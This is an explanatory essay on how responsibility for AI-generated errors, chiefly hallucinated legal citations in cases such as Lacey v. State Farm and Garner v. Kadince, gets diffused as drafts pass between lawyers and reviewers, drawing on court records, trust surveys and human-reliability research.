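# How responsibility for AI errors spreads out as professional work changes hands

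## The terms, and how often AI errors reach the courts

Lawyers, accountants, doctors and consultants increasingly draft documents with AI models, and a draft usually passes through several people before anyone relies on it. For example, an assistant may prompt the model, a colleague may edit the draft, and a partner may sign it before a client or judge acts on it. A handoff is any point where work passes to a person, firm or tool that will use, change or approve it. At each handoff, the recipient can assume that somebody has already checked the work, and the sender can assume that somebody later will. The result is diffusion of responsibility, the general term for responsibility becoming weaker, harder to assign or harder to trace as more parties share a task.

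Courts keep the most detailed record of how this happens. AI models sometimes produce false content presented as fact, which is called hallucination. In a legal brief (a side's written argument to the court), the typical hallucination is a citation to a judgment that no court ever gave. Lawyers in common-law countries such as England and the United States argue from earlier judgments and cite each one by name, volume and page, so a reader can check that it exists. If it doesn't, the judge can order the lawyers to say, often under oath, who wrote the brief, who read it and who signed it. Their answers frequently appear in a public decision.

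### One false citation from model to reader

In *Garner v. Kadince* (2025), the Utah Court of Appeals dealt with a petition that cited *Royer v. Nelson*, a case that does not exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, summarises how the citation got into the petition.

A language model generates text by predicting likely continuations, so it can add a correctly formatted citation to a legal argument even if the case doesn't exist. In one instance, a law clerk without a licence to practise queried ChatGPT and included a false citation from its output in a draft. The clerk knew where the text came from and could have looked the case up.

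Many firms have a reviewer check a draft before it is signed, but neither lawyer on this case reviewed the petition before filing it. A reviewer would have seen an ordinary-looking citation with no trace of ChatGPT, but could have run the same search as the clerk. The lawyers whose names were on the petition told the court that they had not known about the AI. They could still have checked, since a search for *Royer* gives the same result whoever or whatever wrote the sentence. The opposing side knew least about how the petition was produced, yet it showed that the case was in no official database. The judges could have searched too, but they warned that Utah's courts cannot verify every citation and have to be able to trust lawyers to do so.

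Knowledge of the AI's part therefore stopped at the first handoff, while the means of catching the error stayed open to everyone after it.

*Royer* was an easy error to catch. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sort the false citations in real filings into five kinds: a case that does not exist, a case name attached to another case's reference, a wrong page number, a quotation that is not in the judgment, and a real judgment cited for something it does not hold. CourtListener, a free database of court records, has a lookup tool that catches invented cases, but Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that it does not test whether a real case supports the argument. Somebody has to read the judgment to check that, and if the filer does not, the work falls to opponents, court clerks and judges.

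### What a signature certifies

The main American rule on this is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs civil cases in federal trial courts. A lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, must sign every paper. Whoever presents a paper to the court, "whether by signing, filing, submitting, or later advocating it", certifies to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that it has no improper purpose and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a non-frivolous argument for changing it. They also certify, to the same standard, that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to have it after further investigation, and that its denials have a reasonable basis.

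A lawyer gives the certificate by presenting the paper, so it covers text that a clerk, another firm or a machine wrote. A lawyer who made a reasonable inquiry and still missed an error has not broken the rule. That defence is hardly available for an invented case, because any reasonable inquiry would have included looking for the case. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, the judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'".

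A sanctions order is a decision that penalises a lawyer or party for misconduct in a case. It often begins with an order to show cause, in which the court sets out the suspected fault and demands an explanation. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) shows these stages in the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A lawyer was the sole signer of a reply brief in an appeal against an earlier sanction on a colleague at her firm. In December 2025 the court sent her a list of 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in the brief, and asked whether and how she had verified them. She replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges did not find this credible and questioned her further. She then admitted to using AI, but only to organise and tidy her arguments. In February 2026 they ordered her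 to pay $2,500. Appeals courts and state courts can impose sanctions under their own rules and their inherent power to punish abuse of the court's process, so a sanction need not rest on Rule 11.

A lawyer licensed in one state usually needs special permission, called *pro hac vice* admission, to appear in another state's courts. That lawyer often has to work with local counsel, a lawyer already admitted there who also signs or files the documents. In *Versant Funding v. Teras*, a 2025 case in Florida, one lawyer drafted a response with AI and did not check the citation, and local counsel signed and filed the response without checking the citation either. The judge fined the drafting lawyer $1,000 and local counsel $500.

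### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, accountability and liability are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably, and the Utah case shows why it helps to keep them apart. Responsibility is a duty to get something right and openness to blame if it goes wrong. The clerk who put an unchecked citation into a draft had some of it, and so did the lawyers who filed the petition. Accountability is having to explain one's part to someone who can impose consequences. The court called the lawyers to account when it ordered them to show cause. Liability is a legal obligation to pay for or repair a harm. The lawyers had to pay their opponents' fees for dealing with the petition, refund what their client had paid for it, and give $1,000 to a legal charity.

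The lawyers received all three penalties. Neither the clerk who had used ChatGPT nor OpenAI, which makes it, had to pay anything under the order. A person who is to blame for an error may therefore not be liable for it, while someone who never read the text may be.

### Three things that "diffusion" can mean

In psychology, "diffusion of responsibility" means feeling less bound to act when others could act too, an effect found in bystander experiments. In *Ramirez v. Humala*, a 2025 case in New York, a lawyer filed a paralegal's list of eight cases without checking it, and four were fictitious. The judge held that trusting a diligent paralegal is no defence. A court record like this shows that nobody checked the list, but it is weaker evidence of why. A lawyer facing a penalty has reasons to describe an honest misunderstanding, and haste or carelessness would leave the same record.

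When lawyers and managers say responsibility is spread out, they more often mean a fault in how rules assign the duty. The rules may give it to several people at once, as when two lawyers sign one document, or to nobody. The Utah firm had no policy on AI use when the clerk consulted ChatGPT. Court rules reduce this problem by placing the duty on whoever presents the paper, but many business documents have no equivalent signature. A duty is legally nondelegable if a person still owes it after giving the task to someone else.

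The phrase can also describe cases where there isn't enough evidence to establish who or what caused an error. One example is *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court found two fictitious cases in a brief in a criminal appeal. The lawyer accepted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked enough. She could not explain where they came from, and she said that generative AI had not written that part of the brief. The court did not settle where the cases came from. It struck the citations and the arguments that depended on them, referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, and repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

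The same court, the Nebraska Supreme Court, had faced a similar denial earlier in 2026, in *Prososki v. Regan*. It struck a brief full of nonexistent and inaccurate citations, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline. The lawyer had repeatedly denied using AI, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline*. The judges in *Fletcher* looked further into where the errors came from. They searched the case summaries on the free sites that the lawyer in that case had named, found none of the false quotations there, and concluded that AI had drafted most or all of the brief.

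This kind of inference is reasonable but not certain. Liu and colleagues point to a made-up citation in a Puerto Rico filing from 2009, long before ChatGPT, and describe such fabrications as rare. In *Smith*, the missing history made little difference to the outcome because the duty to check came with the brief. That history would matter much more to anyone trying to prevent the next error or share its cost with a software supplier.

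### Many hands and the responsibility gap

One idea from philosophy that comes up often in this debate is "the problem of many hands", which the political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The problem is that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected two common answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group. He preferred to judge each person separately, by what their acts or omissions contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them.

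*The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) is about machines that learn. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they control it. Matthias argued that if a machine changes its behaviour through learning, neither maker nor operator can predict what it will do, and it would be unjust to blame either of them. Society then has to give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

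Thompson's problem of many hands, which can arise without a machine, is that there are too many candidates for blame. Matthias's responsibility gap, where there is no suitable candidate, can arise even with a single operator. The false citation looks much more like Thompson's problem. A lawyer cannot control or predict which case a model will invent, but knows that it may invent one and can regain control by looking up every citation before filing. Matthias's argument is stronger where nobody has a realistic chance to check before the harm occurs.

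### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started the AI Hallucination Cases database in April 2025. In late July 2026, it listed 11 American cases for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for 2026 so far (Langham, 2026). In October, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave a worldwide total of 2,203, of which 1,264 came from 2026, and noted that the cases included judges' own orders. By 23 November, the database held 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

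Most entries involve people representing themselves, though Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800 worldwide. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed a download of the database on 12 October. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 (59%) concerned people without a lawyer and 587 (39%) concerned lawyers. The lawyer entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

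The quarterly totals have since fallen. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. Liu and colleagues' measurements suggest otherwise. On 92 legal drafting prompts, about 25% of the citations from early ChatGPT models were false, against 1.2% for the best model of mid-2024 and 6.6% for GPT-5.1. But the measurements stop in late 2025, and later models may well do better. The latest quarters are also the least complete, since a case is listed only after a court has written a decision and somebody has found it. Elrod observed in February that the errors are now often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to notice. Some of the fall is probably real, but these figures don't show how much.

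British numbers are far smaller. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 entries on 28 October 2026, whereas Lee knew of only two or three cases in February 2025. People without a lawyer account for 64 entries and lawyers or their firms for 18; the other 18 are mixed or unclear. Nearly half come from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports a separate search by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. The two counts measure different things because the Bureau's search also covered other misuse, such as a police officer having Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's statement.

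### What the counts miss

Charlotin lists a decision only if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and, with some exceptions, finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. The database therefore misses errors that no one noticed, that a colleague caught before filing, or that arose in a case that settled before the judge reacted. Coverage is best for the United States because its court records are easier to obtain, so the database is a poor basis for comparing countries. It also excludes errors in audits, consultancy reports and medical notes.

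Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so none of these totals gives an error rate. Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, "all things considered". That is plausible, since American federal trial courts alone receive hundreds of thousands of civil cases a year, but his count covers only the errors that courts caught and wrote about. An entry also does not necessarily mean that the court imposed a penalty. Langham counted 97 monetary sanctions among the 524 American entries for 2025.

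The lists also don't reliably show which tool caused an error. Vaquill found the tool marked only as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American lawyer entries. Lee warns that the British collection includes suspected and disputed incidents, and that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. Such doubts can be lost when a case is listed, as happened with *State v. Smith*. Axis Intelligence, which runs a different tracker of AI failures, included the case and named generative AI as the system involved, although its published rules exclude judgments that leave the origin of a false citation open.

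## How a draft's AI origin is lost when it is passed on

In the Utah case, only the clerk who had used ChatGPT knew it had played a part. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. A model's answer first appears in a chat window or a research tool, next to the prompt that produced it and often a warning to check it. The drafter copies the useful part into an email or a document without the prompt or the warning, and the next person receives the text under the drafter's name.

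The receiver then decides how closely to check the draft based on who sent it, which is usually sensible. An experienced lawyer may get a page number wrong or read a judgment too generously, but rarely invents a case. A colleague reading that lawyer's notes will therefore check the argument and assume the cases exist. If a model wrote the notes, the colleague needs to check first that the cases exist.

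Later editing removes most of the remaining clues. An editor rewrites the sentences in the firm's style, adds their own authorities and tidies the formatting. True and false citations then have the same form, and a reader can't tell which came from the AI and which from the editor.

In an experiment on medical advice by Shekar and colleagues, whose summary Glessmer (2025) quotes, participants rated AI-generated answers as equal to doctors' answers or better, but they trusted answers more when the label named a doctor as the source. Although the participants were not professionals checking a colleague's work, the result suggests that professionals would also trust AI-written text more when it reaches them under a person's name.

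### Lacey v. State Farm

Sworn statements in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in the federal trial court in Los Angeles, document each of these steps. Jackie Lacey was suing State Farm, her insurer, over its handling of a claim, and the two sides disagreed about which internal documents the company could withhold as legally privileged. Mainly because of that dispute, the court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, an outside official who handles part of a case for the judge. On 7 April he asked both sides for an extra brief on the privilege issue.

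Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Lacey. A partner at Ellis George had a trial due to start on 14 April, so he prepared an outline instead of a full draft. He used Google's Gemini and two legal research products with AI features, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. On 9 April he emailed the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning any of these tools.

An associate at K&L Gates wrote the brief. He looked up every case he had found himself and confirmed that it supported his point, but he did not look up the cases in the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George, and he believed the outline's citations were "true, accurate, and already cite checked". A K&L Gates partner read the draft on a Saturday and made general comments without checking the citations. The next day the Ellis George partner approved the text, and his firm took over finalising and filing it. The K&L Gates partner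 "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that this would include a citation check, while the Ellis George partner assumed that the people drafting the brief would do it.

Each firm expected the other to do the same check, and nobody did it. About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

Both firms had some protection against this. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from AI tools until they had completed training, and neither of its lawyers on the brief had access. But that policy covered its own lawyers' use of AI tools, and the false citations came in by email from another firm. The Ellis George partner had read the California bar's guidance on AI and knew he had to double-check AI output.

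A line in the email saying "I used AI for this" might have prevented the error. Wilner evidently thought it mattered, since he wrote that sending the outline without one "realistically put those professionals in harm's way". The associate's behaviour somewhat supports this, because he checked the citations he knew nobody else had vetted. But lawyers facing a penalty have an obvious reason to stress what a colleague had not told them. K&L Gates never asked where the citations came from, and Wilner blamed its lawyers for failing to check them.

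The cited authorities persuaded, "or at least intrigued", Wilner, and he looked some of them up to learn more. One long quotation did not appear in *National Steel Products*, the judgment it was attributed to. Another case, *Booth v. Allstate*, did not seem to exist. He wrote that he had come close to "including those bogus materials in a judicial order", where later readers would have seen them under his name.

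At about four in the afternoon on 14 April, the day of filing, Wilner asked Lacey's lawyers to check those two citations. About two hours later they filed a new version. It quoted real text from *National Steel*, but with the wrong page number, and replaced *Booth* with an Arizona decision. The associate's covering email said the two references had been "inadvertently included". The brief still contained about half a dozen AI errors.

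Wilner found out about the AI only after he had ordered a sworn explanation. On 5 May he struck the briefs, refused Lacey the documents she had wanted, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, about $26,100 of it for his own fees and $5,000 towards State Farm's legal costs. The firms owed this jointly and severally, so State Farm could collect the whole sum from either one. K&L Gates had argued that it should pay nothing because it had not signed or filed the brief.

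Wilner did not penalise any of the lawyers individually. He called the affair a "collective debacle" and accepted their apologies as sincere. Lacey did not have to pay any of the money, but she lost her request because of what her lawyers had done.

### Correcting only what somebody has flagged

Wilner queried two citations that a single reader had happened to find while reading for another purpose. Lacey's lawyers treated these as the only errors, but anyone who knew that a model had supplied part of the outline should have expected others.

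The K&L Gates partner did not know about the AI tools. He thought the errors were probably limited to those two citations and had probably come from the other firm's problems formatting and uploading the document that day. This was plausible given what he had heard, but it was wrong. The Ellis George partner did know about the AI tools, yet he sent round replacements for only the two citations.

The errors came from a batch of unchecked citations from one source. Replacing two of the citations reduced the number of errors from about nine to about six but left the rest of the batch unchecked. To deal with the cause, somebody has to go back to the source, find every passage taken from it and check them all. If nobody can identify those passages, the only safe course is to check the whole document. Time was not much of an obstacle to this, since Wilner ordered a full check on 15 April and three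 lawyers had each finished one by 18 April.

A partial correction also does some harm because the next reader, assured that someone has dealt with the problem, has less reason to look for it.

Even the full check in *Lacey* left some small errors. All three sworn statements offer the same two judgments as better support for the point that *Booth* had been cited for, and they give the same wrong references for both. They cite a 2001 Ohio judgment to volume 9 of its series instead of volume 91, and a 1988 New York judgment to a series that does not cover New York. These look like ordinary typing mistakes copied from one statement to the next, and nothing suggests that AI produced them.

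A Delaware lawyer told the court that he had used AI in a brief but only partly corrected its errors. *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026) is an order by Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes. The lawyer, who represented the plaintiffs, filed the brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, his opponents pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, he told the court that he had revised the text with generative AI, attributed the failure to verify it to a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected brief. The new version still contained the false statements of law, with the quotation marks removed.

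For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, a real judgment, to support the claim that Delaware courts recognise that fiduciaries (people who must act in another's interest, such as company directors) almost always have a financial stake aligned with the company's. As Will noted, this idea does not appear in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit.

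Deleting the quotation marks made this kind of error harder to find. Anyone can search a judgment for a quoted sentence and see in seconds that it is missing. Without the marks, the sentence looks like the lawyer's own summary, and a reader has to go through the judgment to find out that it is wrong. In the terms Liu and colleagues use for false citations, the error had changed from a made-up quotation to a real judgment cited for something it does not hold.

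The opponents objected again. The lawyer replied that his authorities "are real" and complained that the other side should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will answered that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations. In July she ordered him to explain who entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief, how the citations were checked, and why the quotation marks were gone but the propositions remained.

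*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and had filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. In November the court ordered him to pay $2,500. It spared the firm, which had a written policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

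In *Lacey*, the partner who supplied the replacement citations knew about the AI tools, but nobody had yet told Wilner. In *Leiske*, the lawyer told the court within a day, but his correction was no better. People who know that a model was involved know where to look, but someone still has to read the judgments.

A false account of a draft's origin can be worse than none. Brinsa also reports on a federal prosecutor who filed fabricated quotations and then told the court he had filed a draft by mistake, without saying that the errors came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. Mistaken filings do happen, so the court could have believed him, and it would then have had no reason to suspect his other AI-assisted work.

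### Why people don't mention it

The Ellis George partner said he had failed to tell his colleagues about his use of AI tools, and nothing in the record shows that he was hiding it. Other people do hide their AI use, and they have a reason to.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people judge someone who admits to using AI. The more than 5,000 participants included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. One experiment compared students' trust in a professor who disclosed using AI to help with grading, one who disclosed help from a human teaching assistant, and one who disclosed nothing. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in the professor was 16% lower when AI had done the grading. Investors' trust in firms that disclosed AI in their advertising fell by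 18%, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Softer wording of the disclosure did not remove the effect.

In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report that trust fell most steeply when others discovered AI use that a person had hidden. They conclude that being upfront may be the better policy.

That conclusion depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a person loses an amount of trust *d* by disclosing and a larger amount *e* if exposed, and the probability of exposure is *p*. Someone who cares only about trust does better by hiding whenever *p* × *e* is less than *d*, which means whenever *p* is below *d*/*e*. If, hypothetically, being exposed meant losing twice as much trust as disclosing, hiding would be the better choice for anyone who put the risk of exposure below one half.

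The risk is probably far below that for much office work. The AI use in *Lacey* came to light because some of the citations were false, and correct ones would have given Wilner no reason to ask. A drafter who believes the text is accurate will therefore expect nobody to find out that AI wrote it, and a drafter who hasn't checked the text may well believe it is accurate even when it contains a hallucination.

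In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust*, a 2026 follow-up, Schilke and Reimann examined why disclosing AI use reduces trust. They analysed what people wrote about AI use in their own words, then ran an experiment with short fictional scenarios. Disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical, then the person seem less committed to the job, and then the work seem less authentic. Two of these three impressions concern effort and sincerity, so better models would not necessarily change them. Schilke and Reimann also note that people who follow a disclosure rule can lose trust even if their work is just as good.

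The penalty may be smaller where AI use is normal, and the two researchers say it could fade. The form of the disclosure may also matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that detailed notices about AI lowered trust but one-line notices did not. Both kinds made readers check sources more often, as K&L Gates needed to do. But trust in a news article differs from trust in a colleague, and the study did not test whether one-line notices work between colleagues.

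Interviews in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) suggest why some workers don't disclose their AI use. One said of older colleagues who look down on AI that "it's just best not to agitate them". A data analyst had assumed that only junior staff like himself used it, and was surprised to learn that his boss did too. Another participant knew about colleagues' use only from seeing it on their screens. People in such an office can easily underestimate how much of the work they receive comes from a model.

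Bans on generative AI can lead workers to hide their use of it. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports on blind and low-vision software professionals, for whom AI can make up for tools that are awkward to use without sight. Eight of them worked for companies that prohibited generative AI, and some of these admitted to using it secretly. One participant, to whom other employees sometimes report, knew of such use but had "turned a blind eye" when the work seemed better, leaving its AI origin unrecorded.

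These interviews explain why people hide their AI use but cannot show how common this is. The largest survey on that question is *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie and colleagues, 2025), which the University of Melbourne ran with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Of the employees who used AI at work, 57% said they had hidden their use of it and presented AI-generated work as their own, and 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy.

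An earlier survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, Microsoft and LinkedIn's *2024 Work Trend Index*, found that 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks, and 53% worried that using it on important tasks made them look replaceable. The experiments on trust do not measure this fear.

Both sponsors have a commercial interest in the subject, since KPMG advises companies on controlling AI and Microsoft sells an AI assistant that employers can approve and monitor. The answers also depend on what people count as hiding, since someone who uses AI to polish an email may never have thought to mention it. Even if the true figure is half as high, a professional who receives a draft with no note about AI cannot safely assume that no AI was used. A lawyer whom a court orders to disclose AI use has the same problem, because they can report only what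 colleagues have passed on.

### Workslop and the cost to the recipient

"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Niederhoffer and colleagues popularised the term in their September 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*. They work at BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and at Stanford University's Social Media Lab.

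In a survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers, about 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and respondents estimated that it made up about 15% of the content they got at work. Most of it passed between colleagues of equal rank, but 18% went up from staff to their managers and 16% came down from managers or from higher in the company. The sender saved time on the draft, but the recipient spent nearly two hours per incident working out what the document meant, checking it or redoing it.

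The researchers used these answers and the respondents' salaries to estimate a cost of $186 a month for each affected employee. For a company of 10,000 people where 41% are affected, that comes to about $9.2 million a year.

The total depends on guesses by respondents, who had to remember incidents, estimate the hours lost and decide for themselves whether AI had produced the work. The question also described the work as bad, so the survey could not measure how often AI drafts saved recipients time. BetterUp benefits if employers see a costly problem with how their staff behave. The basic finding, that careless AI use moves work to the recipient, is believable without the dollar figure.

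Recipients also thought less of the senders, and 42% saw them as less trustworthy. This fits Schilke and Reimann's results on exposure, though poor work would lower a sender's standing whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Workslop is in one respect less dangerous than other AI drafts, because the recipient notices it. The *Lacey* outline looked like competent notes from a respected partner, and the associate could build on it at once, without the annoyance that workslop causes. A survey of irritated recipients will miss cases like this, in which the sender and recipient both save time and someone further along is harmed.

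Some drafters check their work before they pass it on. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, interviewed 27 people at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. Participants said drafting was rarely the hard part. Most of the important effort went into what the researchers call "release work", making a draft defensible before a client sees it. Participants checked drafts against the standards of their field, traced sources again when the model's references failed, and did some tasks without AI.

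These are workers' own descriptions of early tools, and people tend to describe themselves as careful. But in the businesses, unlike the two law firms, the person who used the AI tool often also answered to the client. That probably matters, because the same person knew where the draft had come from, had the job of checking it, and could lose the client if it was wrong.

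## Why several reviewers can miss what one should catch

In *Lacey*, three lawyers at two firms worked on or approved the brief before filing, and none of them looked up the citations from the outline. A fourth lawyer might have caught the errors, but an extra reviewer helps less if they often miss errors or tend to miss the same ones as everyone else.

### Four reviewers who each miss one error in five

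Suppose each of four reviewers has a 0.2 probability of missing a given error, whether or not the others miss it. The chance that all four miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 16 in 10,000. In litigation, several lawyers often work on one document, as in *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, a Kansas patent case involving invented citations. If the 0.0016 figure were realistic, such a team would hardly ever miss a false citation.

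A person who gets one step wrong is more likely to get a related step wrong too, so engineers who assess nuclear power plants don't assume that errors are independent. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) sets out a method for estimating such risks called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). An analyst using it picks one of five levels of dependence between two actions. If *p* is the chance that the second action fails on its own, then its chance of failing after the first has failed is *p* for zero dependence, (1 + 19*p*)/20 for low, (1 + 6*p*)/7 for moderate, (1 + *p*)/2 for high and 1 for complete.

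Yang and Park (2026) show in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that one formula covers all five levels of dependence. After a first failure, the chance of a second is *d* + (1 − *d*) × *p*, where *d* is the degree of dependence and *p* is the chance of the second failure without dependence. If the first reviewer misses an error, the second repeats the miss with probability *d* and otherwise reads as if alone.

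With *p* at 0.2, the first reviewer misses the error with probability 0.2 and each of the other three with the higher probability. The results for four reviewers are:

| Dependence | *d* | Chance that the next reviewer also misses | Chance that all four miss | Errors let through per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0016 | 16 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.24 | 0.0028 | 28 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.31 | 0.0062 | 62 |
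| High | 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.0432 | 432 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.2000 | 2,000 |

Four highly dependent reviewers miss 27 times as many errors as four independent ones. They even miss slightly more than two independent reviewers, who would miss 400 in 10,000.

### What the formulas assume

The values of *d* are educated guesses. Yang and Park point out that nobody documented a technical basis for them and that the handbook recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

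Yang and Park began to replace them using records of students operating a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated *d* at between about 20% and 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. Each estimate rests on only one or two runs in which both actions failed, and the eight exclude pairs that never failed together, which pushes the figures up. The data also concern successive actions by one operator, which may differ from two people reading the same page. The 0.006 and 0.043 therefore illustrate how quickly protection can disappear, and are not estimates of a real law firm's error rate.

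*Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) raises two further problems with THERP. The method cannot represent a failure that makes the next one less likely, as when an operator who fails to start one pump is then more likely to start the second. Its formulas can also conflict with the laws of probability. If one event happens 70% of the time and another 4% of the time, the second can occur in at most 5.7% of the cases where the first does, but THERP's complete dependence would put the figure at 100%. This conflict doesn't arise for four reviewers with the same miss rate.

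The table has a more serious weakness for document review, because each step depends only on the reviewer immediately before. An error that three people have missed is treated as no harder to find than one that a single person has missed. Real errors differ in difficulty. Suppose one error in nine can be found only by opening the cited judgment, no reviewer opens it, and each reviewer misses one in ten of the other errors. Each reviewer still misses 20% of errors overall, and two together miss 12%, as with high dependence in THERP. But four reviewers miss 11%, compared with 4.3% under THERP, and a hundred would also miss 11%.

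The reviewers in that example miss the same errors because they all do the same kind of reading, not because they are lazy or defer to one another. Two copies of one AI model might have the same problem if they checked each other's work. Another reader of the same kind would add almost nothing, while one person who opens the judgments could find nearly every error.

### Less effort when others share the task

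The best-known experiment on diffusion of responsibility is in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané. Students in New York sat in separate rooms and talked about college life over an intercom. Then a recording made it sound as if one of them was having a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62% for those who believed one other person was listening, and to 31% for those who believed four others were.

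The other listeners did not exist, but we can calculate the victim's chances if they had. If two people each go for help with probability 0.62, the chance that at least one goes is 86%. With five people at 0.31, it is 84%. The victim's chances are about the same with one, two or five listeners, because each person's lower probability of going for help offsets the extra people.

Many of the students who did nothing were visibly upset, so indifference is a poor explanation. They also couldn't find out what the others were doing. A lawyer who receives a brief and can't see whether anyone has checked the citations is in roughly the same position, but has hours to ask and a professional duty to do so. Groups often do better outside the laboratory. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of street disputes in three countries, where bystanders could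 see whether anyone had acted yet. Someone intervened in about nine out of ten disputes, and help was more likely when more people were present.

Research on "social loafing", the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one's own, is closer to document review. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant. One of their tasks was to check an automated system's diagnoses of the state of the plant's reaction chambers. The system made 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes, and participants had to open two readings to check each one fully. Half the participants checked alone. The others were told that a partner was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

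People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, compared with 85 for people with a partner. Together, the two partners covered an average of 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone.

These averages show that almost all the loss came from each person checking less. A person alone left 22% of diagnoses unchecked, so two people working independently and that carefully would have covered about 137. With a partner, each person left 41% unchecked, and two such people choosing at random would cover about 120. The actual pairs did slightly better than that, so their gaps did not overlap more often than chance would predict. THERP's formulas would not capture the drop in individual checking because they keep *p* fixed and change only the dependence between failures.

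A small experiment can easily miss a real benefit, and 125 may well be better than 112. But the second person added far less than an independent check would have. The gap also grew over the session, as people working alone checked slightly more and people in pairs checked slightly less.

Participants with a partner knew they were not solely responsible for the checking. Yet they reported about as much motivation as those who worked alone, and did not feel significantly less liable for the result. If the same is true of professionals, a lawyer who swears they took a shared review seriously may be sincere and still have checked less than usual.

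Cymek and colleagues were following up work by Domeinski and colleagues (2007), which had found the same drop in individual checking and a higher risk of overlooking failures. People working alone in those earlier experiments checked nearly everything, which left a pair almost no room to do better. The system in the 2016 experiment never made a mistake, so that experiment could measure only checks, not missed errors. Cymek's next study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), measured missed errors in two experiments. People who shared the task found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined result was no better than one person's.

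That study also tested a remedy by leading some participants with a partner to expect feedback on their individual performance. They checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and the pair did better than a single person. Loafing therefore seems to depend heavily on whether anyone will know who did the checking. A firm that records only that "the team" reviewed a document recreates the conditions in which the second person added little.

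### Trust in the machine and in senior people

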